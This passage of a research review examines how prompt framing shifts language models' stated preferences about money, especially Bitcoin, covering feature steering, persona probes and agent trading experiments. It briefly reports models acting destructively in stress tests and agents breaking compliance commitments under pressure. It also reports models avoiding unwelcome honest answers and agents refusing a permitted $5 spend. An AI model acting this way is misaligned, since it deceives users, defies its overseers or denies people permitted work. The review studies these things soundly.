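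The choice of model had a very large effect in this study. For example, 4% of the respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, but under the casual prompt Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 34% and GPT-5.4-mini predicted 0%. When the researchers repeated the test one to two months later, the benefit of the formal prompt for GPT-5.4-mini had grown from 0.057 to 0.125, so a single estimate of a wording effect may soon be out of date.

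Some preferences also persist when the emphasis changes. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave six models a shuffled list of 200 story requirements, divided equally between style, events, characters and setting, and had them choose 20. The models chose style requirements 1.78 times as often as event requirements. Style made up about 35% of all choices, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

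The researchers gave each model basic instructions or instructions that stressed either technical quality or creativity. Compared with the basic instructions, the creative ones increased choices about setting by 36% and reduced those about characters by 29% and events by 19%. These shifts make sense because the creative instructions asked for unconventional stories. The share of style choices did not change significantly under any of the instructions. Letting the models decide how many requirements to choose, instead of fixing the number at 20, changed no category's share by more than three percentage points.

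Jung and colleagues therefore have good evidence for a general preference for style, and much weaker evidence for any fixed ranking of the other elements. Similarly, in financial judgments, a model might reliably avoid one asset under every reasonable set of criteria while its first choice depends on the criteria in the prompt.

### Judgments about investments

Financial analysis offers a more direct comparison with the money survey, because the presentation can change while the facts stay the same. In *Managing LLM Bias in Investing*, James Tait and Brian Pisaneschi (2026) gave several models positive and negative versions of identical financial information, and the models evaluated it differently. They did this work for the CFA Institute, a professional association for investment managers and analysts. Their experiment resembles Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem more than Wu's experiment,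 since the task and the role stayed the same.

Tait and Pisaneschi also compared ways of reducing the effect, and found that balanced prompts and human intervention both worked better than warning the model about bias. The Bitcoin Policy Institute used an instruction similar to a warning, telling models that they had no loyalty to any currency. Such an instruction may do little if the rest of the prompt still favors some answers, and rewriting the list of criteria would probably do more.

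Material with no financial content can also influence a choice. In an experiment reported in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), models saw images unrelated to the payoffs and then chose between a safe asset and a risky one. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. The models' estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good hardly changed and stayed close to the mathematically correct values.

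The pictures therefore changed the models' choices but not their beliefs about the asset. If Zheng had asked only for probabilities, the pictures would have seemed to have no effect. So checking a model's explanations for factual errors won't always reveal why it picked Bitcoin over a bank deposit. What it says about supply and counterparty risk could be accurate under every frame, even as its choice changes.

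Auburn University's *Testing how AI makes investment related decisions* (2026) reports that Stace Sirmans, Javad Keshavarz and colleagues found newer versions of the models less susceptible to framing and anchoring. In anchoring, an irrelevant number pulls a judgment toward it. Mentioning a year-old share price, for example, influenced a model's response. Their study appears to be the one that LeCompte's *AIs Only Human?* (2026) describes as a test of 48 models for 11 biases.

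Although the newer versions were more neutral in some ways, they were much more averse to losses, giving up potential gains to avoid the risk of losing money. If this carries over to questions about savings, newer models should choose volatile assets such as Bitcoin less often. Bitcoin's share of the savings answers did fall in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's follow-up, but the change in the mix of developers could explain that equally well.

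### The dispute over coherent values

The best-known evidence for stable preferences in language models comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which required models to choose between outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

The researchers then tested whether a single scale of value could explain all these choices. They gave each outcome *x* an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because a model doesn't always answer the same way. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

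P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If one outcome's average value is 1 higher than another's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose it about 84% of the time. A random or contradictory set of choices would fit this formula badly. The fit improved as the models got larger.

The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Their preferences also carried over to some questions without fixed options, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option they were estimated to value most more than 60% of the time.

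Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the values they measured in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended on superficial details. They reworded and translated the questions, changed the option labels, added typing errors, and placed the questions after long software logs. The resulting values correlated strongly in every case.

These checks are good evidence that the models don't answer at random, but they tested a narrow kind of framing. For example, "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?" ask for the same thing. None of the variations gave the model a new role or new criteria. A model could pass all of these checks and still rank Bitcoin first for an autonomous agent and fifth as reliable money.

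Strong correlations are also easier to get when the outcomes are very different. Under almost any sensible wording, a model will rank $500,000 above $10 and both above an asteroid impact, and these easy comparisons keep the correlation high even if many close ones change. Trhlik and colleagues found both a high correlation and many changes in close comparisons. Choosing between a stablecoin and a bank deposit is also a close comparison.

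Khan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with opinion questions from international surveys. They listed the answers in ascending or descending order and asked for either a number or the full text of the answer. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical variation between countries among human respondents, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the order of the answers could therefore change the result of a study that compares a model's values with those of Germans and Nigerians.

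The two groups disagree most directly about how GPT-4o values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had estimated that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked it to compare lives from 11 countries on two rating scales. The four-point scale made the model favor one country, and its answers produced a ranking. The five-point scale added a "No preference" option, which the model chose every time, so all 11 countries received the same score.

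This wasn't an exact replication, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates between lives. They also tested only one model. But neutral answers were also very common in Mahajan and colleagues' tests, so GPT-4o doesn't seem unusual.

Khan and colleagues conclude that a model largely constructs its answers in response to the format of the question. Someone who agrees with Mazeika could reply that developers train models to say that all lives are equal, and that a forced choice reveals a bias hidden by this polite answer. People also give respectable answers when they can, and researchers have long used indirect methods to find prejudices that people won't admit to.

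The forced choices seem to contain some information. If GPT-4o had no leaning, it should have picked at random or by position, and swapping the order of the options would have made the countries come out equal. But the ranking disappears whenever the model may decline to rank, so it poorly predicts what the model will do when it has that option. The ranking may matter in a system that has to allocate a scarce resource and can't treat the options as equal. Testing that would require a task in which the neutral answer leads to a worse outcome, so that a model with a real preference has some reason to express it.

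Neither side's evidence rules out the other's main claim. Khan and colleagues say that preferences may be stable in narrow cases, and that their results don't make value surveys fundamentally invalid. Those cases probably include preferences among the wide-ranging outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and preferences about style in fiction. Preferences are much less likely to be stable when a close choice is presented under a new role or with a neutral option added. Because the Bitcoin Policy Institute discouraged neutral answers, its survey can't show how often the models would otherwise have declined to pick any option, including Bitcoin.

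## Why a frame moves the answer

A new role or list of criteria could change a model's answer for at least four reasons. The model may apply the criteria in the prompt, as a good adviser would. A term such as "censorship resistance" may make Bitcoin a likelier answer simply because the two often appear together in training text. If the prompt casts the model as an autonomous agent, it may answer as it expects such an agent to. Or it may infer which answer the questioner wants.

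All four could push a savings answer toward Bitcoin, so the Bitcoin Policy Institute's data can't separate them. Small changes to its prompts might.

| Explanation | Change to the savings question | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows the criteria | Replace "censorship resistance" with "nobody can block a payment" | Bitcoin's share stays about the same |
| Terms retrieve associations | Drop the criterion, but mention that another agent enjoys podcasts about censorship resistance | Bitcoin does better than with no mention at all |
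| The model plays the role | Keep the eight criteria, but make the model a household's adviser | Bitcoin's share falls |
| The model infers what the questioner wants | Say that a central bank, or a Bitcoin advocacy group, is running the survey | The answers move toward the sponsor's presumed view |

The role test is imperfect because a household and a software agent have different needs, so the same criteria could lead to different answers. More than one explanation may be true. Nobody seems to have run these tests on the money survey, but researchers have run similar ones on other questions.

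### Following criteria or reacting to words

Kim and colleagues describe three things that a prompt can change: the standard for judging an input, the salience of different information (how much it stands out), and the construal of the task (what kind of problem the model treats it as). In the money survey, the eight criteria make some properties salient. The model could construe a question about five-year savings as one about safekeeping or investment returns.

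Experiments with small models varied the standard, salience and construal while keeping the inputs the same. For the standard, models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. When the prompt stressed contradictions, Qwen3-4B recognized 97.0% of them instead of 80.7%. For salience, models were told to look for evidence against a claim. Mistral 7B then recognized 29.9% of refuted claims instead of 10.8%, although it picked out the relevant evidence less accurately. Changing the construal, for example by presenting a question as a comparison, had weak and inconsistent effects.

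The clearest shifts went in the direction of the emphasis, as the criteria explanation predicts. But under the contradiction prompt, the smallest model, SmolLM2, recognized more contradictions while the share of "neither" pairs it labeled correctly fell from 22.2% to 0.6%. This looks more like a pull toward one label than careful use of a standard.

Wording can change a model's answer by emphasizing a value without naming it. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote dilemmas, for instance describing a harmful post as "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reversed 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 21.5% for plain paraphrases. These rates are closer to a worst case than to a typical frame's effect, because the new wording always favored the option the model had originally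 rejected. The two descriptions of the post also arguably make different claims about it.

The best evidence for the association explanation comes from research on semantic leakage, a term from *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024). A model told that a man likes yellow, for example, may say that he drives a school bus. To test whether this is just a bad inference about the man, *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) attached the detail to somebody else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

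Chen and colleagues then asked models to guess the gender of someone who had walked past a place such as a flower shop. For concepts stereotypically linked to women, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% with a neutral sentence to 34.8%. Across all concepts, mere presence in the scene had 73% of the effect of direct involvement, such as shopping there.

If this carries over to money, the words "censorship resistance" could push models toward Bitcoin even where the property is irrelevant. But eight of the nine models were small, and the prompts were only a sentence or two long. Wu's unnamed profiles are also evidence against a purely associative explanation, because most models ranked a decentralized instrument with a fixed supply low as reliable money, even though that description should evoke Bitcoin. Association may influence which assets a model considers, with the stated purpose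 influencing how it compares them.

### A Bitcoin feature inside one model

Wu looked for the causes of these answers inside Gemma 3 27B, one of the models in the ranking experiments. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, few of which have a clear meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognizable topic. In steering, a researcher adds a feature's pattern to the activations or subtracts it as the model runs, and sees how the output changes.

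Wu searched a dictionary of 16,384 features at layer 16, using 60 prompts about Bitcoin, other cryptocurrencies, traditional finance and unrelated subjects. Feature 11887 was active on 73% of the Bitcoin prompts and on none of the others. In a later test it responded to all 45 prompts about Bitcoin, whether favorable or not, and weakly to 3 of 50 others. The feature therefore seems to represent the topic of Bitcoin rather than approval of it.

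Steering with this feature nonetheless changed the model's choices. Without steering, Bitcoin beat two of seven other assets when Wu compared the probabilities the model gave to their names. It beat all seven when Wu amplified the feature to about the peak strength it reaches on ordinary Bitcoin text, and none when Wu suppressed it. None of 320 random controls had as large an effect. With the feature amplified to that strength, the model could still produce usable lists for unrelated tasks, such as ranking planets by size. At nearly twice that strength, it failed in three of five tasks.

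A further test described the assets only by their attributes, without naming them. Amplification shifted the model toward the Bitcoin-like instrument in all nine versions, which Wu takes as evidence that the feature represents a concept and not just a word. But the shift may partly reflect the model becoming less decisive about unnamed instruments in general. Wu measured preference as a margin, the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other, so zero means even odds. The model started with a strong preference against the Bitcoin-like instrument, and amplification only weakened it, moving the average margin from −7.45 to −5.90. Amplification also weakened the model's preference when neither instrument resembled Bitcoin, from 5.52 to 3.09.

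The portfolio test was closer to a real financial task. Wu had the model repeat its budget allocations for the 324 investor profiles with the feature amplified and then suppressed, with these average results:

| | Baseline | Amplified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's share | 8.5% | 13.7% | 3.9% |
| Share of all cryptoassets | 22.3% | 23.6% | 16.2% |

Amplification raised Bitcoin's share in 182 profiles and lowered it in 14. Most of the increase came out of the shares of other cryptoassets. More risk-tolerant investors still received more Bitcoin than cautious ones, so the model kept responding to the profiles. None of 50 random features moved Bitcoin's share as much.

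### Steering under different frames

Wu also steered the same feature under ten frames. The margins below compare Bitcoin with its competitors, averaged over seven assets and three paraphrases:

| Frame | Change | Baseline | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe asset | +2.58 | −2.78 | −0.20 |
| Medium of exchange | +1.83 | −2.29 | −0.47 |
| Reliable money | +1.96 | −2.04 | −0.08 |
| Reserve asset | +1.69 | −1.54 | +0.15 |
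| Payment system | +1.40 | −0.85 | +0.55 |
| Store of value | +0.66 | −0.10 | +0.56 |
| Autonomous agent | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| Inflation hedge | +0.13 | +0.57 | +0.70 |
| Crisis | −0.60 | +1.18 | +0.58 |
| Investment | −0.43 | +1.49 | +1.06 |

With natural logarithms, a margin of −2.78 means odds of about 16 to 1 against Bitcoin, and +1.49 means about 4.4 to 1 in its favor. The agent frame produced nearly even odds, although every usable ranking under that frame put Bitcoin in the top three. So the size of a framing effect can depend heavily on the answer format.

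Amplifying the feature helped Bitcoin most under the frames that had worked against it. Wu argues that the feature has little effect where the model already favors Bitcoin. For example, a question about a crisis may already activate much of what the model has learned about Bitcoin, so amplifying the feature adds little. But this would explain a change near zero, not the declines under the crisis and investment frames.

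Another reason seems to be that a strong artificial signal about Bitcoin outweighed much of the frame's influence. The amplified margins all fall between −0.47 and +1.06, a range about a third as wide as at baseline. This would explain why Bitcoin gains most under the frames that had disfavored it and loses some of its advantage under those that had favored it.

### Assets that the prompt never names

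Steering shows that a feature can change an answer, but not that the model normally uses that feature. Wu therefore also built attribution graphs, which trace how much different features contribute to an answer. The method uses a replacement model, which approximates the original using parts that are easier to interpret.

In five of six prompts, features related to both Bitcoin and gold became active before the model answered, even though the prompt named neither asset. The frame changed their relative influence, which matched the model's choice. Removing a feature linked to one asset made the model less likely to choose that asset, and amplifying it usually made the model more likely to. Both effects were weaker when the prompt named the two assets, perhaps because the model then had the same information from several places.

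The frame thus appears to affect the competition between assets that the model has already retrieved. Wu found no separate mechanism for judging money. The parts of the model that drove choices between forms of money also drove choices between products and between environmental options. This would make sense if the model applied whatever criteria it found in the prompt. But the graphs would look much the same if the model had merely learned to associate "crisis" more strongly with one asset than with the other, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

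The internal evidence also covers only the Gemma 3 family, and the graphs cover one model and a small set of prompts. Nothing yet connects feature 11887 to the features in the graphs. Steering worked very unevenly across model sizes. Gemma 3 12B has a feature that responds just as selectively to Bitcoin, but its effect on choices was larger than that of only 62% of random features. So a model can represent an asset distinctly without that representation having much effect on its choices. Outsiders also can't repeat this work on the survey's Claude models, because their weights are private.

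### Playing a role and pleasing the questioner

Some evidence from model activations, partly from the same model, also supports the role explanation. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the model's preferences from its activations. The probe scored harmless responses 4.52 points above harmful ones under the model's default persona, but 1.15 points below them when the prompt assigned an evil persona. A similar probe trained on another model's representation of the text didn't reverse, so the content of the conversation alone doesn't easily explain the change.

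Beckmann and Butlin (2026), who both also worked on the original study, conclude in *Where is the Mind?* that the probe tracks the current persona's preferences, not preferences the model has independently of any role. If they are right, a survey of "autonomous agents" measures the preferences of the autonomous-agent persona, and the model may have no more basic preference about money.

The probe may instead measure compliance with the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering along the probe's direction can make the model choose a task that goes against its persona. This is some evidence against the compliance reading, but the steering didn't work on the larger Qwen model they tried. The probe also predicted the evil persona's preferences only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24. None of the experiments gave the model money to manage.

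A model may also behave the way an experimenter appears to expect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which actors all give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. When the system prompt described a routine group task, none of the three models went along with the wrong answer. When it named the Asch experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B went along in 83.3% of trials, sometimes after stating the correct answer. The two Llama models stayed at or near zero.

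Bose notes that the label may have worked as an instruction, since the word "conformity" describes the expected behavior. A false label would help separate the two readings, but Bose hasn't tried one. The difference between models matters either way, because a survey could be measuring guesses about the experiment in one model and not in another.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) and *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) both cite earlier findings that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, increases when users state a view in the first person. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's system prompt includes no user opinion about money, so ordinary sycophancy probably explains little of the survey's result. A model could still have inferred from the criteria what kind of answer the survey's designers had in mind.

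### Framing effects among human raters

Models may learn some of their sensitivity to wording from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If superficial wording affects the raters' judgments, it may also affect the reward model's scores.

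Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found such reactions in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a differently worded version 0.

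Large individual differences don't necessarily distort the average. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. The reactor prompts, which averaged 79.6 and 64.7, are more worrying because collecting more ratings wouldn't remove a difference that mostly goes one way. Their equivalence is debatable, though, since one is about increasing reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms and the other is about maximizing power output.

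Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people about two pairs of equivalent items. The average shift was 17.7 points, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant, and only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, since two people would have to change their ratings enormously to move the averages that far.

Reward models show some humanlike framing effects. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that their scores respond more to differences among positive words when a prompt asks about the best thing ever, and more to differences among negative words when it asks about the worst. The paper suggests that asking raters only which response is better may make reward models less sensitive to bad answers. It does not trace a framing effect from raters to a finished language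 model. Researchers could look for one by collecting ratings of the same answers under two wordings of the rating question, training a reward model on each set, and comparing the language models trained with them.

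## What models say they would choose and what agents do with money

In March 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute called its models' answers "revealed preferences". In its follow-up, which observed no real spending or saving, the institute instead called them "preferences expressed in response to economic questions".

The difference matters to anyone who plans around the numbers. Suppose a company runs wallets for 1,000 AI agents that hold $100 each. If the agents saved in Bitcoin as often as the models chose it in the first survey, the company would need to store about $79,000 in Bitcoin. But that forecast is reasonable only if the agents control their money, the wallets can hold Bitcoin, and the models act as they said they would.

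### Do models act on their answers?

Models' general statements often predict their decisions poorly, even when both are only text. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values and 3,000 realistic dilemmas. The values the models claimed had an average correlation of 0.32 with the values behind their decisions. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41.

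The models' decisions were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. Another model's decisions predicted what a model would do much better than that model's own questionnaire answers did. So the fact that models from every developer favored Bitcoin for savings doesn't show that any of them would act on that preference.

*Alignment Revisited* measures the gap as a difference between two probabilities:

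D = |P(follows the principle in a specific case) − P(endorses the principle in general)|

The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about risk, which are closest to decisions about savings, the gaps were 0.466 and 0.260, respectively. With a gap of 0.371, a model that endorsed caution 90% of the time might act cautiously only about half the time.

Some of these gaps probably aren't inconsistencies. In one pair, the general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, and in the specific case the model had to choose a partner as "Peter". A model can answer that most people care more about looks and still answer that Peter doesn't, without contradiction. In another pair, the general question was whether models should avoid gender stereotypes, but in the specific case the model had to choose "she" or "he" for a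 nurse, with no neutral option.

How well a model's behavior seems to match its self-description also depends on who rates the behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their actual responses. For one trait related to helpfulness, the correlation was 0.53 when judge models rated the responses and 0.18 when people rated the same ones.

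Even when agents usually do what they say, their promises may not help predict which agents will break their word. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents to commit to compliance before putting them under pressure. All three models made a strong commitment in every run, then broke it in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because every agent made a commitment, there was no way to use the commitments to tell which runs would go wrong.

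Wang and colleagues required models to carry out the tasks they chose, and found a preference that models might not report. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The average effect they report implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The models also agreed less about which professional tasks to take on than about which questions to answer, so agreement in a survey may weaken when the choice involves work.

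*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the gap between knowing and doing "widens sharply" when models act as autonomous agents. In the stress tests it describes, models that did well on tests of moral judgment sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted. But the stress tests took place in hypothetical companies and other artificial settings, without real money.

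### Five dollars to spend

In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents the details of a real prepaid card with $5 on it. In the prompt, they called the money a gift, told each agent to do whatever it wanted with the money online, and added "please spend it". Seven agents refused, one stalled, and three chose to donate to charity.

The researchers wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, and ran each set-up only once. It is still a useful contrast with the survey because Claude Opus 4.6 was tested in both. In the survey, the model usually chose Bitcoin. When the researchers offered it the card through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it declined and wrote that it had "no use for purchases". The survey discouraged this kind of answer by banning disclaimers.

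The refusal doesn't show that Claude's survey answers were false, because Claude also objected to using somebody's card details. It had found a draft of the paper in its working folder and guessed that it was part of an experiment. Among the other agents, MiniMax 2.5 concluded that the gift was a scam, and GPT-5.1 advised the researchers to freeze the card. Claude's browser extension cited a rule against entering card numbers, even with the owner's permission. These responses probably reflect security training more than what the models would do with money of their own.

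The choice of charity seemed to depend on information about the agent's user. With account memory on, ChatGPT's browser agent gave the $5 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and explained that this suited the account holder's work as a cybersecurity researcher. With memory off, it chose Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity. Each version was run only once, so the charity could have changed by chance, and the agent's explanation is better evidence that memory mattered. If memory did matter, the agent was acting partly on the user's preferences. An agent with savings might similarly choose Bitcoin for a Bitcoin enthusiast.

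None of the agents bought Bitcoin, but this is weak evidence against the survey because the instruction to spend the money ruled out saving it. The refusals are more relevant, because the survey assumed an agent that makes its own economic decisions, and most of these agents refused to make one even when they had permission.

The researchers contrast the refusals with Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop for weeks, buying stock and setting prices. They conclude that economic agency is a "deployment privilege" rather than a property of a model. The evidence for this is thin, but it makes sense that a model will spend more readily when a company has given it a budget, tools and a job that involves spending.

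### Agents trading their users' money

In another experiment, 3,505 agents traded users' money for 21 days. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe the market, which their company ran, in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. Each user deposited ether with one agent, set five sliders and could write instructions, but only the agent could make ordinary trades. Every few minutes, the agent chose to buy, sell or do nothing.

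All the agents used the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. They could trade only 12 memecoins (tokens based on jokes or internet culture), because the operator's software blocked everything else. Money that an agent didn't invest stayed in ether because the user had deposited ether. An observer looking only at the wallets might wrongly conclude that the model liked memecoins and chose to save in ether.

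The same model could look timid or reckless depending on the instructions set by its user. Agents spent about 2% of their available ether on a purchase at the lowest trade-size setting and about 95% at the highest. The activity slider raised the share of turns that ended in a trade from 2.8% to 16.8%.

Small changes to the prompt mattered as well, as the developers found in tests before launch:

- When they moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of the agents' reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. The wording of the sentence stayed the same.
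- When they suggested how often agents should do nothing at each activity level, the model treated the numbers as targets. Agents on the highest setting then traded less often than agents on the middle one.
- The market regularly eliminated its weakest token and compensated the holders. When the prompt emphasized the falling price, agents rushed to sell, placing 4,938 orders in three hours. Leading with the compensation and explaining the rules more clearly helped to raise the share of money invested from 42.9% to 78.0%.

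These are framing effects on trading decisions, not just on stated preferences. The first comes closest to changing only the emphasis, although it measures what the agents mentioned, not what they bought. The third also gave the agents clearer information, so better understanding may explain some of the improvement.

The model's own leanings could still affect its choices among the permitted tokens. In a related test, MEMEbench, the researchers rebuilt trading situations and rotated the tokens' names while keeping the market data the same. Over 18,560 runs, models chose tokens with animal names more often, even though they cited market data in their explanations. In Wu's experiments, the name Bitcoin had little effect when the options were as different as gold and Treasury bills. Names may matter more among memecoins because little else distinguishes them.

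The agents also influenced one another through their trades. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within an hour. They couldn't communicate, but each purchase raised the trading volume that the others saw. A survey that questions each model separately can't predict this kind of rush, even if every answer is sincere.

### What agents pay with

Agents that pay over blockchains mostly use USDC, a dollar stablecoin. On x402, a system the crypto exchange Coinbase built to let software pay for online services, USDC accounts for 98.6% of agent transactions on Ethereum-compatible networks and 99.7% on the Solana blockchain, according to the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz (2026). The crypto firm Keyrock also found that nearly all current agent payments settle in USDC, according to Crypto News Australia's *AI Agents Are Starting to Spend Money Online*.

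The x402 percentages only weakly support the survey's finding that stablecoins were the most common choice for payments. Coinbase designed x402 for stablecoin payments, so an agent that uses it has little opportunity to choose anything else. The percentages would probably be much the same even if every model preferred Bitcoin. They also leave out agents that pay by card.

The choice of payment system often settles the choice of money. *Your Software Is About to Start Paying Its Own Bills* describes four systems for agents:

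| System | Developer | What it handles |
|---|---|---|
| Card credentials for agents | Visa | Card payments |
| AP2 | Google | Permission to spend on a user's behalf |
| Machine Payments Protocol | Stripe and Tempo | Stablecoins, cards and Bitcoin's Lightning Network |
| x402 | Coinbase | Stablecoins |

Coinbase also offers a tool that lets models such as Claude and Gemini make payments for customers. Those payments will be in stablecoins, according to IBM's *Will the biggest user of stablecoins be agentic AI?* A developer who installs the tool has therefore chosen the currency before the model receives its first request.

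The Machine Payments Protocol would be a better place to look for preferences because it supports several kinds of money. A researcher could give agents equal balances in dollars, a stablecoin and Bitcoin, keep the fees equal, and record which they spend first. This still wouldn't directly test the survey's savings result, because an agent might spend its stablecoins to save its Bitcoin or because the seller's prices are in dollars.

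The GENIUS Act, a US law, also restricts the options. It limits who can issue stablecoins and bans interest on balances, according to CryptoSlate's *BlackRock says clear US rulebook turns stablecoins into payment method*. The interest ban makes stablecoins less attractive for five years of savings than an account that pays interest, whatever model the agent uses. If agents pay with stablecoins but save in something else, the law may be part of the reason.

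### From survey result to savings layer

Some readers soon treated the survey as a clue to how agents will behave. Byron Gilliam, for example, suggested in his Blockworks newsletter that old Reddit threads, posts and podcasts might shape the economic behavior of future agents.

Robbie Mitchnick, head of digital assets at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, made a similar argument three weeks after the survey's release. He told a conference that agents were "very unlikely" to use Fedwire and SWIFT, two systems that banks use for transfers. *BlackRock's Mitchnick Says AI—Not New Tokens—Will Shape Crypto's Future* (Bartek, 2026) quotes him calling crypto "computer-native money". This argument is about which systems suit software, so it doesn't depend on what models say they prefer. It also supports stablecoins at least as well as Bitcoin.

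By October 2026, BlackRock was describing Bitcoin as a possible long-term savings layer for agents, with stablecoins for everyday payments. This was neither a product launch nor a forecast of immediate adoption, according to *BlackRock sees bitcoin as a savings layer for AI agents* (Thompson, 2026), a machine-generated article with no human review. The article also describes the Bitcoin Policy Institute's survey and repeats the survey's caveat about prediction. BlackRock's idea matches the survey's main finding, but this isn't independent evidence that agents will behave this way.

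BlackRock also has a commercial interest in demand for Bitcoin because it runs the largest fund that holds Bitcoin directly, with more than $76 billion in assets (The Block, 2026). Some of its other research is more cautious than the phrase "savings layer" suggests. In a December 2026 paper, BlackRock found that wider use of blockchain-based financial products may not raise the value of the networks' own tokens (EconoTimes, *BlackRock Finds Network Growth Alone Does Not Ensure Token Value*, 2026). Agents could therefore make huge numbers of stablecoin payments without creating much demand for those tokens.

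BlackRock's advice to human investors is even more modest. Mitchnick (2026), in *Re-Underwriting Bitcoin*, acknowledges Bitcoin's steep fall since October 2025 and notes that it sometimes moves with other risky assets when markets are under stress. He calls it a "potential" hedge and reports that, over the previous ten years, putting 1% to 2% of a traditional portfolio into Bitcoin would have improved returns relative to risk. An agent that followed this advice with the survey's 100,000 units would hold 1,000 to 2,000 of them in Bitcoin, which would not have counted as choosing Bitcoin under the survey's rule for split answers.

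## How to measure framing sensitivity

The same answers can look stable by one measure of framing sensitivity and unstable by another, so the choice of measure matters. Researchers also need to know how much the answers would vary if nothing important had changed.

### Four measures

Write p_f(k) for the share of answers that pick option k under frame f. The simplest measure is the range of one option's share across all the frames:

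range(k) = max p_f(k) − min p_f(k)

The range is easy to explain, but it depends only on the two most extreme frames and never shrinks as researchers add more frames. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a steadier measure from earlier work by Zhuo and colleagues, which averages the absolute difference over every pair of prompts.

Total variation distance compares the whole mix of answers under two frames, f and g:

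TV(f, g) = ½ × Σ |p_f(k) − p_g(k)|, summed over all options k

The distance between two frames' answer mixes runs from 0, when the mixes are the same, to 1, when they have no answer in common. A distance of 0.3 means that at least 30% of the answers from one frame would have to change to match the mix from the other.

The share of variance due to the frame measures how well the frame predicts individual answers. For a yes-or-no outcome such as choosing Bitcoin, with equally many answers under each frame and an average share of p̄, the formula is

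share of variance = [average of (p_f − p̄)²] / [p̄ × (1 − p̄)]

This is 0 if every frame gives the same share, and 1 if the frame alone decides every answer.

Researchers can also measure how often the most common answer changes between two frames. They find that answer under each frame for every model and scenario, then report the proportion of cases in which it differs. This is useful to a company that has to pick one kind of wallet, but it misses any shift that leaves the most common answer the same. For example, it might miss a fall in Bitcoin's share from 95% to 55% but count a fall from 51% to 49%.

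### Two worked examples

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's survey can supply a yardstick for these numbers. Its savings and settlement questions each drew 2,268 answers:

| | Savings | Settlement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 1,794 | 701 | +1,093 |
| Stablecoins | 153 | 984 | −831 |
| Fiat and bank money | 137 | 200 | −63 |
| Other cryptocurrencies | 35 | 205 | −170 |
| Tokenized assets | 96 | 0 | +96 |
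| Unclassified | 53 | 178 | −125 |

The absolute differences add up to 2,378. Half of that is 1,189, and dividing by 2,268 gives a total variation distance of 0.524.

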